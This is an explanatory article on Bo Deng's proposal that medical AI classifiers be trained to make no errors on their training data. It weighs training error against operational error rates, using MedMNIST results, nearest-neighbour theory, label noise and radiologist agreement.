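# Known errors in medical AI: whether devices that make them may be used, and what a patients' bill of rights might require

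## The claim that medical AI should have no known errors

Medical AI is software that takes in data about a patient, such as an X-ray or blood test results, and returns a diagnosis, risk score or warning that a clinician can act on. Developers build most of it by machine learning, which means they fit a program to thousands of past cases with recorded answers instead of writing the diagnostic rules themselves. These programs make mistakes about some patients, and doctors, regulators and courts have to decide how much error to accept. In April 2026 Bo Deng, a mathematician at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, proposed an unusually strict standard under which medical AI should not make mistakes its developers already know about, and patients should have a right to AI that meets this standard. The more familiar view is that every method of diagnosis errs, so the error rate is what should be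 controlled.

### A wrong answer on a stored X-ray

Deng (2026) reports in *Error-free Training for MedMNIST Datasets* that a program trained conventionally on 78,468 chest X-rays gave the recorded answer for 97.012% of them, counting only the first label attached to each image. The program was therefore wrong on about 2,345 of the X-rays it had learned from.

For each of the 2,345 errors, the developer has the X-ray and its recorded answer on file. Anyone with access can run the program on that X-ray and get the same wrong output each time, because a finished program of this type returns the same result for the same input until somebody changes the program.

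Such a program is a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, in the simplest case "disease" or "no disease". The answer recorded for a case is its label. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *MedMNIST v2*, assembled the collection that Deng used, 18 sets of small biomedical images meant for research and teaching. Their chest X-rays come from a public archive of 112,120 images of 30,805 patients. Text-mining software, rather than a doctor re-reading each film, had produced the labels, a yes or no for each of 14 diseases. Yang and colleagues shrank every X-ray from 1,024 × 1,024 pixels to 28 × 28, which keeps fewer than one pixel in a thousand. They warn against any clinical use of the data, since images that small may no longer show the disease. The 2,345 wrong answers are therefore failures on a research benchmark, and no hospital acted on them.

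Because labels can be wrong, a "mistake" here strictly means a disagreement with the label, which can be far from the truth. *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (Borfitz, 2026) quotes Leo Anthony Celi, a physician and research scientist at MIT, in whose view models trained on routine health records learn how hospitals collect data, from whom and with which devices, but little about the disease or the person.

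Developers normally set aside some of their labelled cases instead of fitting the program to all of them. Yang and colleagues divide the chest X-rays into three parts. The 78,468 images in Deng's example are the training data, the cases to which the developer fits the program. Another 11,219 are validation data, which help the developer choose between versions and decide when to stop training. The last 22,433 are test data, which the developer does not use during fitting, so they can stand in, imperfectly, for future patients. A high score on the test data is evidence that the program can handle new cases, while a high score on the training data shows that it can reproduce the answers it was given.

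The best of the standard methods that Yang and colleagues tried was 94.8% accurate on the chest X-ray test data. This figure covers all 14 diseases, so it is not directly comparable to Deng's 97.012%. High accuracy can mislead when a disease is rare, because a program can score well by almost never reporting it. For this reason, medical researchers usually split accuracy into two numbers. The counts below, invented for illustration, are for a classifier that looks for pneumonia in 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have it.

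| | Has pneumonia | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the patient | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Classifier clears the patient | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears, here 855 out of 950, or 90%. Overall accuracy is 89.5%. A program that cleared everybody would have a higher accuracy, 95%, and a specificity of 100%, but it would be useless because its sensitivity would be zero.

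Yang and colleagues also report a measure that avoids this problem. It is roughly the chance that a program ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1. The best method scored 0.778 on the chest X-rays, which is much less impressive than 94.8%.

### Deng's argument in four premises

A training error is a wrong output on a case the model learned from, like the stored X-ray above. Error-free training means training a model until it gives the recorded label for every case in its training data.

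Deng developed the argument over three papers. Deng (2023), in *Error-free Training for Artificial Neural Network*, introduced a method for error-free training, tried it on images of handwritten digits, and already listed health care management and medical expert systems among its future uses. Deng and Heath (2025), in *Toward Errorless Training ImageNet-1k*, supplied a definition of learning and a remark about medicine. The 2026 paper brought these together with a demand about approval and patients' rights. Put in order, the argument runs:

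1. Developers can train a classifier so that it makes no mistakes on its training data.
2. Error-free training is necessary and sufficient for a classifier to avoid repeating its mistakes.
3. Nobody should use on patients a device that is known to repeat its mistakes.
4. Regulators should therefore not approve conventionally trained models, and patients should have a right to systems that are free of training errors and that developers can retrain to remove errors found later.

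Premise 1 is a mathematical and practical claim, and it is the easiest to check, by running the finished program on its own training data and counting its errors. Deng reports success on 15 of the 18 MedMNIST sets. Deng says the other three contain identical images with different labels, so a program that gives one answer per image cannot match every label.

For premise 2, Deng and Heath define learning as "not making the same mistake twice". They write that in practice this means a developer can train the model error-free every time, and they call this criterion "both necessary and sufficient".

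The reasoning for "necessary" seems to be that if the program still gets the stored X-ray wrong when training ends, it will get it wrong whenever it is given that image again. By this definition, such a program has not learned from the case.

The argument for "sufficient" is that when someone finds a new mistake in a device already in use, the developer can add the case to the training data with the right label and retrain until the model makes no errors on that case or any of the older ones. Deng described this procedure in 2023 as cumulative training, in which the model learns from new cases while keeping what it learned from the old ones. The procedure is a guarantee only if training can reach zero errors every time, so premise 2 depends on premise 1.

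The third premise is ethical. Deng and Heath write that medicine and healthcare are fields "where repeating errors must not be tolerated". Much of the premise's appeal comes from the word "repeating". Deng concedes that all systems err. The complaint is about errors that somebody has already found and the developer could remove, but that remain in the product.

Premise 4 is actually the conclusion, and it contains two requirements. The device must have zero training errors when it is approved, and it must remain capable of being retrained, since retraining matters only after the device is in use and new mistakes are found. Deng places both requirements in a future patients' bill of rights, but someone could accept either without the other. For example, a hospital might insist that a supplier correct mistakes its staff report without caring whether the first version matched every label in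 an archive.

### "Known operational errors"

Deng's 2026 paper describes the problem with conventionally trained devices as "known operational errors", but its evidence concerns training errors. Deng used the training portions of the MedMNIST sets and did not report results on the test portions.

An operational error is a wrong output on a patient while the system is in use. A wrong output on a training X-ray doesn't change the treatment of the person in it, who was examined long ago, but one on a patient who comes into the emergency department tonight could affect that patient's care. The program has no label for the new X-ray, so the error may go unnoticed for weeks, or perhaps forever.

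A known error is a specific mistake, or kind of mistake, that someone has identified and recorded. A developer can quickly list every training error by comparing the device's outputs with the labels. No such list exists for operational errors, because someone must first find the right answer through a biopsy, a second scan or the later course of the illness. So a developer can record and remove every training error in a device that still makes an unknown number of operational errors.

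If a program fails on a stored X-ray, it may also fail on new patients whose X-rays look much like it, and correcting the stored case may correct those too. Deng and Heath point out that a neural network, the type of program they use, is built from continuous functions, so small changes to the input tend to leave its behaviour similar. Each training case should therefore have a neighbourhood of similar inputs that get the same answer. Deng and Heath leave the size of these neighbourhoods to future studies, and for the 2025 paper they chose not to run their models on the validation images.

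If the neighbourhoods are large and cover most new patients, removing training errors also removes many operational errors, and Deng's phrase is a fair shorthand. If they are small, a device with no training errors could still be wrong about new patients at least as often as its conventionally trained counterpart. Premise 3 draws its moral force from harm to patients, while premise 1 concerns stored images, so a reader who gives "known errors" the same meaning throughout will find the argument either much stronger or much weaker than it is.

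### The opposing view, and two standards that sound alike

The opposing view is that every way of reaching a diagnosis sometimes fails, including having a doctor read the X-ray instead of software. No device is free of errors, so requiring one would deny patients good but imperfect devices that could have helped them. Patients and doctors need a measurement of how often the device is wrong, and a judgement that this is acceptable given the alternatives.

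One argument for the first step is that health data overlap. Carlos Gershenson, a professor of innovation at Binghamton University, makes it in a December 2025 article in The Conversation. Two patients can have the same recorded history and measurements but different conditions. A program that has only the record must give both the same diagnosis, so it will be wrong about one of them however well it was trained. Gershenson concludes that human supervision may always be necessary where health is at stake. His conclusion is more cautious than the opposing view requires, but it rests on the same premise.

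In *Risks of AI Prediction Performance Should Be Measured*, published by United Nations University in February 2024, Tshilidzi Marwala imagines a man who arrives at a hospital when no doctor is available. A nurse has his lungs X-rayed and asks an AI system whether he has a pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung), and the system answers no. Marwala argues that the system should also give its confidence level, such as 80%, and that measuring this confidence should be mandatory in health care.

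A confidence figure of this kind applies to one answer about one patient. The operational error rate is the share of patients, or of a stated group of patients, for whom the system is wrong in use. The two are consistent only if the confidence figures are calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. Checking this requires counting errors across many patients.

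"No known errors" and "a known error rate" are easy to confuse, but a device can have either without the other. Suppose one company trains a classifier until it matches every label on 50,000 X-rays, then sells it without testing it on new patients. The device has no known errors, but nobody can tell a patient how likely it is to be wrong about them. A second company tests its classifier on 10,000 new patients, finds 300 errors and publishes the result, so its device has 300 known errors and a known error rate of 3%. Deng's standard, which requires no known errors, would allow the sale of the first device but not the second, at least until the company has retrained it. The rival standard, which requires a known error rate, would reject the first device and allow the second if 3% is acceptable. Whether it is acceptable depends on the kind of error, since missing a pneumonia has different consequences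 for a patient than a false alarm.

A company also can't use the same data to meet both standards. If the second company adds its 300 errors to the training data and retrains until the model makes no errors on that data, the device again has no known errors, but the 3% figure applies only to the old version. The company can't use those 300 cases to test the new version, because the model has been trained on the answers. In the 2023 paper, Deng recommended going further and using error-free training on all the test data before release. A developer who follows that advice gets a model that is right on every labelled case the developer has, but must collect cases from new patients before anyone can measure its error rate.

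Requiring a known error rate is demanding, and hospitals could not be assumed to know the error rates of the devices they used. In a KFF Health News story that Scientific American carried in January 2025, Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the immediate past president of the American Medical Association, said of how hospitals check algorithms in use, "We have no standards." He could not name one for evaluating or monitoring a deployed model, whether or not it used AI.

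## Training error: mistakes on the cases a model learned from

Premise 1 of Deng's argument, that developers can train a classifier to make no mistakes on its training data, is essentially correct. Premise 2, that this is necessary and sufficient to stop the classifier from repeating its mistakes, is true only if "repeating" a mistake means misclassifying exactly the same stored image again.

### How the method reaches zero errors

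A neural network computes its answer from a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers usually set them by gradient descent. They measure the mismatch between outputs and labels (the loss), work out which small change to each parameter would reduce it, make those changes and repeat. The procedure can stall at a setting where no small change helps, although the network still gets some images wrong. In 2023 Deng proposed "gradient descent tunneling" as a way from such a setting to one with no errors. It works by altering the data for a while:

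1. Train the network by ordinary gradient descent, and sort the training images into those it gets right and those it gets wrong.
2. Replace each wrong image with a copy of an image that the network gets right, preferably one with the same label. On this altered data set the network already makes no errors.
3. Turn the replacements back into the originals a little at a time, by blending the two.
4. After each change in the blend, run gradient descent until the error count is zero again. If it does not get there, go back and try a smaller change, for example half the size.
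5. Stop when every image is the original.

In symbols, the network trains on (1 − λ)D̄ + λD, where D is the original data, D̄ is the altered data and λ rises from 0 to 1. Deng proves that the error-free settings form a continuous path from λ = 0 to λ = 1 if every blend has an error-free setting and gradient descent started near that setting leads back to it. These conditions can matter in practice. The procedure failed with one common type of network and one range of starting values, and Deng writes that the most likely reason is that the loss was not smooth everywhere.

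The method also becomes "extremely slow and unreliable" on more than about 50,000 images, Deng reports in the 2026 paper. Deng therefore divides the work among many small networks. For ChestMNIST, the chest X-ray set, Deng used 256 networks in 16 groups of 16. Each X-ray belongs to one group, and all 16 networks in that group learn from it, so each network has to fit roughly 4,900 images instead of 78,468. In some other sets, the networks in a group work on different versions of the image, such as its red, green and blue channels.

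Each network labels the image, and each group takes a majority vote. The group with the largest majority alone decides the answer, a rule Deng calls winner-takes-all, and a tie goes to the group with the smaller loss. This works very well for training images. The 16 networks in a training image's own group have all learned its label, so their vote is unanimous, and a group that is wrong about the image can at best tie with them.

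A new patient's X-ray has no group of its own, so it lacks the unanimous vote that secures the right answer on a training image. The training results cannot show how well the groups do without that vote. Deng and Heath had a related problem with an earlier version of the design, which they tested on ImageNet, a collection of more than 1.2 million everyday photographs. Their networks fitted on average about 99.9% of the photographs in their own share. But the combined model, using three versions of each photograph, was right on only 86.8% of the same training photographs, because networks that had learned from other photographs could outvote the right ones. Using 17 versions raised the figure to 98.3%.

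### The images with two labels

Deng's models fitted 15 MedMNIST sets completely, 11 of them with only ordinary gradient descent. On the other four, tunneling removed the last errors, about 200 in all, some 190 of them in one set of 89,996 images of colon tissue. Deng has published the parameters of three of the models, so outsiders can rerun those. Premise 1 therefore holds for data of this size.

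On the three datasets with conflicting labels, Deng reached 100% accuracy after removing 10 images from ChestMNIST (again counting only the first label), 2,906 from OCTMNIST (scans of the retina) and 885 from TissueMNIST (kidney cells).

In both OCTMNIST and TissueMNIST, the number of images Deng left out equals the number of errors tunneling could not remove. An accuracy of 97.019% on OCTMNIST's 97,477 scans means 2,906 errors, and 99.465% on TissueMNIST's 165,466 cell images means 885. The numbers would match if Deng kept one copy of each conflicting image and dropped the copy whose label the network did not reproduce. In that case, Deng would have used the network's output to choose which diagnosis to keep, rather than taking a second look at the scan.

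It would help to know how the conflicts arose. Some may be filing errors, which a doctor could correct. Others may come from shrinking the images, since two different scans can become the same picture at 28 × 28 pixels. Lindholz, Ruppel and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Medical Imaging*, dropped 12 of 305 synthetic MRI images as near-duplicates that could not be told apart at this resolution. If shrinking is the cause, leaving the images out of the training data won't help patients, because people with such scans will keep arriving and the device will have to give them an answer.

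Leaving out images with conflicting diagnoses can also remove the hardest part of the task. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) describes a collection of 5,318 photographs of the back of the eye, of which 942 belonged to groups of identical photographs filed under more than one diagnosis. In 167 of the 464 groups, the two diagnoses were glaucoma and healthy. Removing all the groups eliminated 26.5% of the collection's glaucoma images but only 3.9% of its images of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. A model could then make no errors on the remaining images partly because the cases that are hard to tell apart had been removed.

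### The same data sets, scored on new images

Other researchers have published results on the test portions of MedMNIST, which Deng did not use. *Combinatorial Network-Based Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Image Analysis* (Wachira, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares about twenty methods, including one that it proposes. The table shows some of these results beside Deng's. ResNet-18 is a standard image network, used here on images 28 pixels wide. Several of the other methods, including the proposed one, use larger versions of the images.

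| Data set | Task | Training images | Deng, training accuracy | ResNet-18, test accuracy | Best test accuracy in Wachira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloodMNIST | 8 types of blood cell | 11,959 | 100% | 95.8% | 99.1% |
| OrganSMNIST | 11 organs in CT slices | 13,932 | 100% | 78.2% | 81.3% |
| DermaMNIST | 7 types of skin lesion | 7,007 | 100% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| FractureMNIST3D | 3 types of fracture | 1,027 | 100% | 50.8% | 57.9% |
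| RetinaMNIST | 5 grades of diabetic retinopathy | 1,080 | 100% | 52.4% | 68.5% |

Deng's training accuracy is 100% in every row, while test accuracy ranges from nearly perfect to only slightly above half. Training accuracy of 100% therefore indicates little about accuracy on new images. The test results come from other people's models, so they do not show how well Deng's would do.

RetinaMNIST was among the easiest sets to fit, and ordinary gradient descent was enough to do it. On its 400 test photographs, however, the best method in the original MedMNIST v2 comparison graded only 53.1% correctly. The network in *ORViT-DR* (2026), designed to grade diabetic retinopathy from small images, reached 57.0%. Even the 68.5% that Wachira and colleagues reached in September 2026 means that nearly a third of the photographs were graded wrongly.

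By contrast, Deng could not fit OCTMNIST completely, yet *MedMamba* (2024) reports a test accuracy of 92.9% on it. Small collections are easy to memorise but hard to generalise from, so the sets on which error-free training is easiest can be those on which it is the weakest evidence of accuracy on new cases.

### Perfect scores without a neural network

The simplest program with no training errors is a lookup table. It stores each training image with its label, returns that label whenever it receives the image again, and labels every other image "healthy". It never repeats a mistake on a stored case, but it would be useless in a hospital because it would miss every new case of disease.

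A more sensible program of this kind uses the nearest-neighbour rule. In the usual definition, given in *A Simple CW-SSIM Kernel-based Nearest Neighbor Method for Handwritten Digit Classification* (2010), the program finds the stored examples most similar to the new one and takes a majority vote among their labels. If it uses only one neighbour, it copies that neighbour's label. A training image is its own nearest neighbour, so this version makes no training errors as long as no image has two labels. *Disjunctive Normal Networks* (2014) shows how to build a neural network that also makes no training errors, for any finite training set with two categories. Deng cites general theorems to this effect from 1989 and adds a practical way to build such a network.

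The nearest-neighbour rule is also a useful model of error-free training, because Deng describes the result of such training in much the same way. Training divides the space of possible images into cells around the training images, and a new image gets the label of the cell it falls in. Statisticians have known for decades how often the simplest version of this method is wrong.

When patients with identical data have different conditions, as in Gershenson's argument, even the best possible classifier makes some mistakes. Its error rate is called the irreducible error. Suppose 10% of the patients whose X-rays look a certain way have pneumonia. The best rule clears all of them and is wrong about 10%. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each patient the diagnosis of the most similar training case. If the training set is very large, that case's X-ray looks practically the same as the patient's,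 so it also has a 10% chance of being pneumonia. The rule is wrong whenever only one of the two has pneumonia, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%.

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart turned this reasoning into a general bound in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (1967). For a task with two classes and irreducible error R\*, the error rate R of the nearest-neighbour rule approaches a value in the range

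R\* ≤ R ≤ 2R\*(1 − R\*)

as the number of training cases grows without limit. A rule that memorises everything therefore ends up with at most twice the unavoidable error. This is a surprisingly good result for so crude a method, but doubling the number of wrong diagnoses would be a serious matter in a clinic. The bound also promises nothing for a collection of 1,080 photographs, where the nearest neighbour may not be very near.

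Irreducible error depends on what the data record about each patient, so better data can lower it. RetinaMNIST seems to be an example. The signs of diabetic retinopathy are mostly fine structures, and *A Shared-Backbone Approach for Multi-Task MedMNIST Classification* (2026) suggests that these may be lost when photographs are shrunk to 28 pixels. ResNet-18 scored 49.3% when Yang and colleagues enlarged the small photographs to 224 pixels, which adds no detail. The same type of network scored 61.5% in *Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection* (Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2024), which used photographs with real detail at 224 pixels. Training on the small images cannot recover the detail that shrinking removed, even though a network can memorise every image's label.

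### When one label in ten is wrong

Wrong labels cause a different problem. Suppose a disease is always visible on an X-ray, so the irreducible error is zero. A developer has 10,000 X-rays labelled "disease" or "no disease", but a random 10% of the labels are wrong. The best possible rule reports what the X-ray shows. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the most similar training image, which we assume comes from a patient with the same true condition. Both rules then classify 10,000 new patients.

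| | Best rule | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the 10,000 training labels | 1,000 | 0 |
| Wrong answers about 10,000 new patients | 0 | 1,000 |
| Apparent errors if 10% of the new patients' labels are also flipped | 1,000 | 1,800 |

The last row comes from the same calculation as before. The copied label and the patient's label disagree when exactly one is wrong, which has a probability of 18%.

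A regulator who demanded zero training errors would reject the rule that is right about every patient and approve the one that is wrong about a tenth of them. If "mistakes" in premise 2 means mistakes about patients, this is a counterexample to it. Having no training errors is neither necessary for a faultless device nor sufficient for a good one. The nearest-neighbour program becomes much more accurate if it takes a vote among 11 neighbours instead of copying one. It then disagrees with about 1,000 training labels but is wrong about only around 3 of the 10,000 new patients.

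Deng could reply that the developer should correct the labels first. If the labels are correct and the disease is always visible, the best rule has no training errors either, and the conflict disappears. But the developer has to find the wrong labels. In the example, they are exactly the 1,000 cases where the best rule's answer differs from the label. A model that reproduces every label has no such differences, so it doesn't help locate them, and Deng's method exposes a conflict only when two images match pixel for pixel.

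Some researchers use disagreement in this way. *Confident Learning* (2019) describes a method for finding suspect labels in ImageNet so that a developer can remove them before retraining. In *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020), researchers corrupted 40% of ImageNet's training labels and let the model's predictions gradually override the recorded labels. The corrected labels matched the originals for 81.1% of the images, up from the 60% left uncorrupted. Real labelling errors are less random than these, and a model may well learn a consistent mistake. Still, forcing training error to zero removes disagreements that a developer could use.

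### Networks that fit noise

A neural network might handle wrong labels better than a nearest-neighbour rule does. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues took 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and gave each a random label. Standard networks still reached zero training error, but they did no better than guessing on new photographs. When trained on the true labels, networks of the same design also reached zero training error and classified most new photographs correctly.

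The training error was zero in both cases, so it could not distinguish a useful network from a worthless one. Deng's method would not distinguish them either, because according to Deng it can fit any finite data set without double labels. A company could shuffle the diagnoses in its archive, train a device on the shuffled data and sell it with no training errors.

This danger is usually called overfitting. In *Iterative Misclassification Error Training (IMET)*, Singh and Guggilam (2025) describe the standard worry that medical datasets are often small and that models memorise their noise instead of learning patterns that carry over to other patients. For this reason, textbooks long taught that a model should not fit its training data too closely.

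Later research suggests that lesson is too simple. In *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off* (2019), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues described a pattern called double descent. As a model gets larger, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, peaking around the size at which the model can only just fit all its training data. If the model grows well beyond that size, the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. This happens because a model that can only just fit the data has to distort its predictions to match every wrong label, while a much larger one can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to find a fairly smooth fit.

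This supports error-free training in general, but it is a problem for Deng and Heath's aim of finding the smallest network that can be trained fully. They mention one with 20 hidden nodes for handwritten digits. The smallest network that can fit everything is, almost by definition, the size at which double descent predicts a peak in error on new cases. The peak may be low when the labels are clean, as they mostly are for digits, but label noise raises it.

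Bartlett, Long and colleagues worked out when fitting noise does almost no harm, in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2020). A simple model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of measurements can fit every training case, noise included, and still predict almost as well as the best possible rule. The data must vary in far more directions than there are training cases, and these directions must hardly matter for the prediction. The model can then spread the effect of the noise so thinly over them that it barely affects predictions for new cases.

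Real networks seem to meet such conditions only in part. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022), Mallinar, Simon and colleagues argue that networks trained to fit noisy labels usually fall into a middle category. Their predictions do not collapse, but they are measurably worse than the best possible and get worse as the noise increases. The nearest-neighbour rule is also in this category. In *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023), Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir proved that noisy labels do lasting damage to small networks with only one input measurement, but almost none to those with very many. The ImageNet experiment in *Self-Adaptive Training* also suggests the middle category. Under ordinary training, corrupting 40% of the labels reduced accuracy on the validation photographs from 76.8% to 69.5%, although part of that loss may come from having fewer correct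 labels to learn from.

Researchers do not agree on how to explain all of this. Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that long-established theory can account for benign overfitting and double descent, and that much simpler models show both. Poggio (2026), in *Intelligence and its Fundamental Principles*, writes that "we still lack a fundamental understanding" of why deep learning works. A regulator who wanted to know whether a particular device had overfitted benignly would have to test it on new cases, because no theorem would give the answer.

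One argument favours fitting every case. Vitaly Feldman showed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that when data contain many rare subgroups, a model may have to memorise single examples to get close to the lowest achievable error. Medicine has many rare conditions. If an archive has only one X-ray of an unusual tumour, a model that memorises it may recognise the tumour in the next patient, but a model that treats its label as noise will miss it. But the training procedure cannot distinguish a single unusual case from a single wrong label, and a rule of zero training errors makes the model memorise both.

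### Is overfitting an illusion?

Deng calls overfitting "an illusion becoming an urban legend". Deng argues that, among all possible parameter settings, those that fit every training image form a kind of surface. The settings that fit every image set aside for testing form another, and the two surfaces meet because a model could be trained on both sets together. Deng concludes that a perfect fit to all the data always exists, and that the only bad models are those that fall short of it. Deng regards what others call overfitting as a detour that some searches take on the way to the training surface, moving further from the goal before reaching it.

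The surfaces do meet, at least when no image has two labels. But a developer needs the labels of the second set to find the meeting point, and nobody has the labels of future patients. Training on past cases leads to some point on the first surface, and points on that surface can differ a lot in how they classify new cases. Even with the same data and network, the result depends a good deal on chance. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) reports 50 separate training runs of one network on BreastMNIST, a set of 780 breast ultrasound images. Test accuracy averaged 82.0%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points.

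Deng's 2023 paper relies on such differences. It notes that there are infinitely many error-free settings and recommends looking for "those which are good for test data". This implies that other error-free settings are worse for test data, so a model can fit its training data perfectly and still predict badly, which is what most people mean by overfitting. The nearest-neighbour rule with flipped labels has the same fault without any search through parameter settings, so a detour in the search cannot be the cause.

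Deng has stronger evidence against the old rule of thumb that zero training error is itself a warning sign. In the 2023 experiments on handwritten digits, accuracy on the test digits was always better after tunneling than after ordinary training alone. Digits are a favourable case, since almost anyone can read them and nearly all the labels are correct. The 400 test photographs of RetinaMNIST would be a harder trial. *WisdomNet* (2026), which also aims at error-free classification, describes a network that refuses to classify doubtful cases. The paper is more cautious than Deng, warning that ending training as soon as the training error reaches zero may not be enough to prepare the network for difficult test cases.

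### A retaken X-ray

Suppose a device misses a pneumonia, and the developer adds the X-ray to the training data with the right label and retrains the device until it makes no errors on that data. The next day the patient has another X-ray, this time breathing in a little more deeply and standing slightly to the left, so nearly every pixel is different. If the device misses the pneumonia again, a doctor would say it has repeated its mistake. But it has not repeated it under the definition that makes premise 2 true, because the second X-ray is a new input and the device still gives the right answer to the first.

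The guarantee therefore covers a file, but "never the same mistake twice" has moral appeal because of what it would mean for patients. For the guarantee to help them, a correction to one image has to carry over to others that resemble it. The neighbourhoods that Deng and Heath describe would allow this if they were large enough, but one could be too small to contain any X-ray that a hospital will ever take. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013) that changes too small for a person to see can make a network misclassify a picture it had got right. However, they searched for the most damaging changes, and an ordinary retake is a much milder test.

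Indirect evidence suggests that corrections often carry over to near copies. Scanners that record the retina in thin slices produce consecutive images that are almost identical. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (2022) compared test results when such neighbours were split between the training and test data with results when they were kept together, using three collections, including the one from which OCTMNIST comes. Splitting them raised the measured performance by between 0.07 and 0.43 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Networks are evidently better at near copies of their training images than at images of other people. A correction therefore probably helps with a retaken X-ray, but it may help much less with the next patient who has the same disease. A wrong label would presumably affect near copies in the same way.

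A developer could measure this directly, because collections with several images of the same patient or lesion already exist. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) describes skin lesions with up to six photographs each in DermaMNIST's source data, as well as pairs of nearly identical photographs that may show one lesion at different times. The developer could train a model on one photograph of each lesion until it makes no errors on those photographs, then count its errors on the others. Deng has not reported such an experiment, and without one, the claim that error-free devices do not repeat their mistakes holds only for the stored images.

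## Operational error: mistakes on patients and how their rate is measured

A device can match every label in its archive and still be wrong about the next patient, so its operational error rate must be measured separately. This requires running the device on patients whose data were not used to build it, finding out what each patient actually had (often the hardest part), and stating which patients the result applies to.

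### When experts disagree about the right answer

The reference standard is the diagnosis or finding that evaluators treat as correct when they count errors. A biopsy or an operation can supply it for some diseases. For much imaging software, it is the opinion of one or more specialists, and specialists do not always agree.

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa (κ), because simple percentages make it look better than it is. Suppose two radiologists each report a certain finding on 20% of X-rays. If they picked the X-rays at random, they would still agree on 68% of them (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that they cover:

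κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two radiologists agree on 84% of the X-rays, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had two consultant radiologists independently label 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals without seeing the patients' histories. The study measured agreement using a version of κ that penalises a clash between "present" and "absent" more than one involving "uncertain". Agreement was 0.67 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) but only 0.15 for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung). A model trained on one radiologist's atelectasis labels and tested on the other's would have a high measured error rate even if it had learned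 the first radiologist's judgement perfectly.

Breast imaging gives similar figures. In *Beyond Cancer Detection*, five radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, rated mammograms taken with a contrast dye. Their agreement was κ 0.68 on breast density and 0.54 on how strongly normal tissue took up the dye. They then settled their differences by discussion, and the researchers used the agreed ratings as the correct answers for both training and testing. Another five radiologists might have agreed on different ratings.

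Some findings are much clearer than atelectasis. *Report-Level Impact of DL Assistance on Teleradiology Quality Support for Brain Metastases* reports that two neuroradiologists looking for cancer that had spread to the brain agreed with each other at κ 0.96, while the software agreed with their joint verdict at 0.77. Because the reference standard is so firm, most of the shortfall is probably the software's own error, whereas with atelectasis nobody could tell whether it was.

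Specialists also disagree about whether somebody has made a mistake. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, 12 radiologists looked for errors in written reports, and agreement between pairs of them ranged from κ 0.02 to 0.66.

Gitau (2026) argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that a test accuracy of 94% measures agreement with particular annotators, which may differ from being right about 94% of patients. The example is multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors diagnose partly by the share of plasma cells in the bone marrow. The World Health Organization's criteria require at least 10%, or 50 cells in a count of 500. Plasma cells range continuously from normal to highly abnormal, and experienced haematologists classify the borderline ones differently, so a disagreement over two or three cells can decide whether a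 patient meets the threshold. When two haematologists disagree about such a cell, Gitau thinks neither is simply wrong, because each applies a slightly different version of a standard that nobody has fully written down.

Gitau therefore treats correctness as several requirements. Experts must supply the labels, and the developer should publish how far those experts agreed. The system must report its uncertainty. If it gives a cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being something else, reporting only "plasma cell" hides the uncertainty, which is what the doctor most needs to know. The performance figures must reflect what matters clinically, and the hospital must use the system in a way that lets someone catch its mistakes and answer for them.

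A device could meet any of these requirements and fail the others. Deng's standard covers only agreement with the labels, which it takes as given. However, Gitau's argument is strongest for borderline cells. Many diseases eventually become evident, for example when a missed tumour grows, and then it is clear that one of the two experts was wrong. The accountability requirement concerns the hospital more than the output, and nobody can count a failure to meet it as an error on a patient. Errors are still worth counting when experts disagree, but the disagreement is a reason to publish κ beside every error rate and, for findings like atelectasis, to distrust small differences between devices.

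### Labels taken from reports and medical records

Specialists cannot re-read hundreds of thousands of X-rays, so the builders of the largest collections used software to extract labels from radiologists' written reports. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, explain that such software has trouble with negation and expressions of doubt. In one example they show, the report of a patient with lymphoma concludes that there is no sign of pneumonia, but the software labelled the X-ray "pneumonia". *ChexFract* (2025) describes the same software making the opposite mistake. It missed many fractures that radiologists had clearly reported, because they used words outside its list. The researchers had a language model relabel the entire test set.

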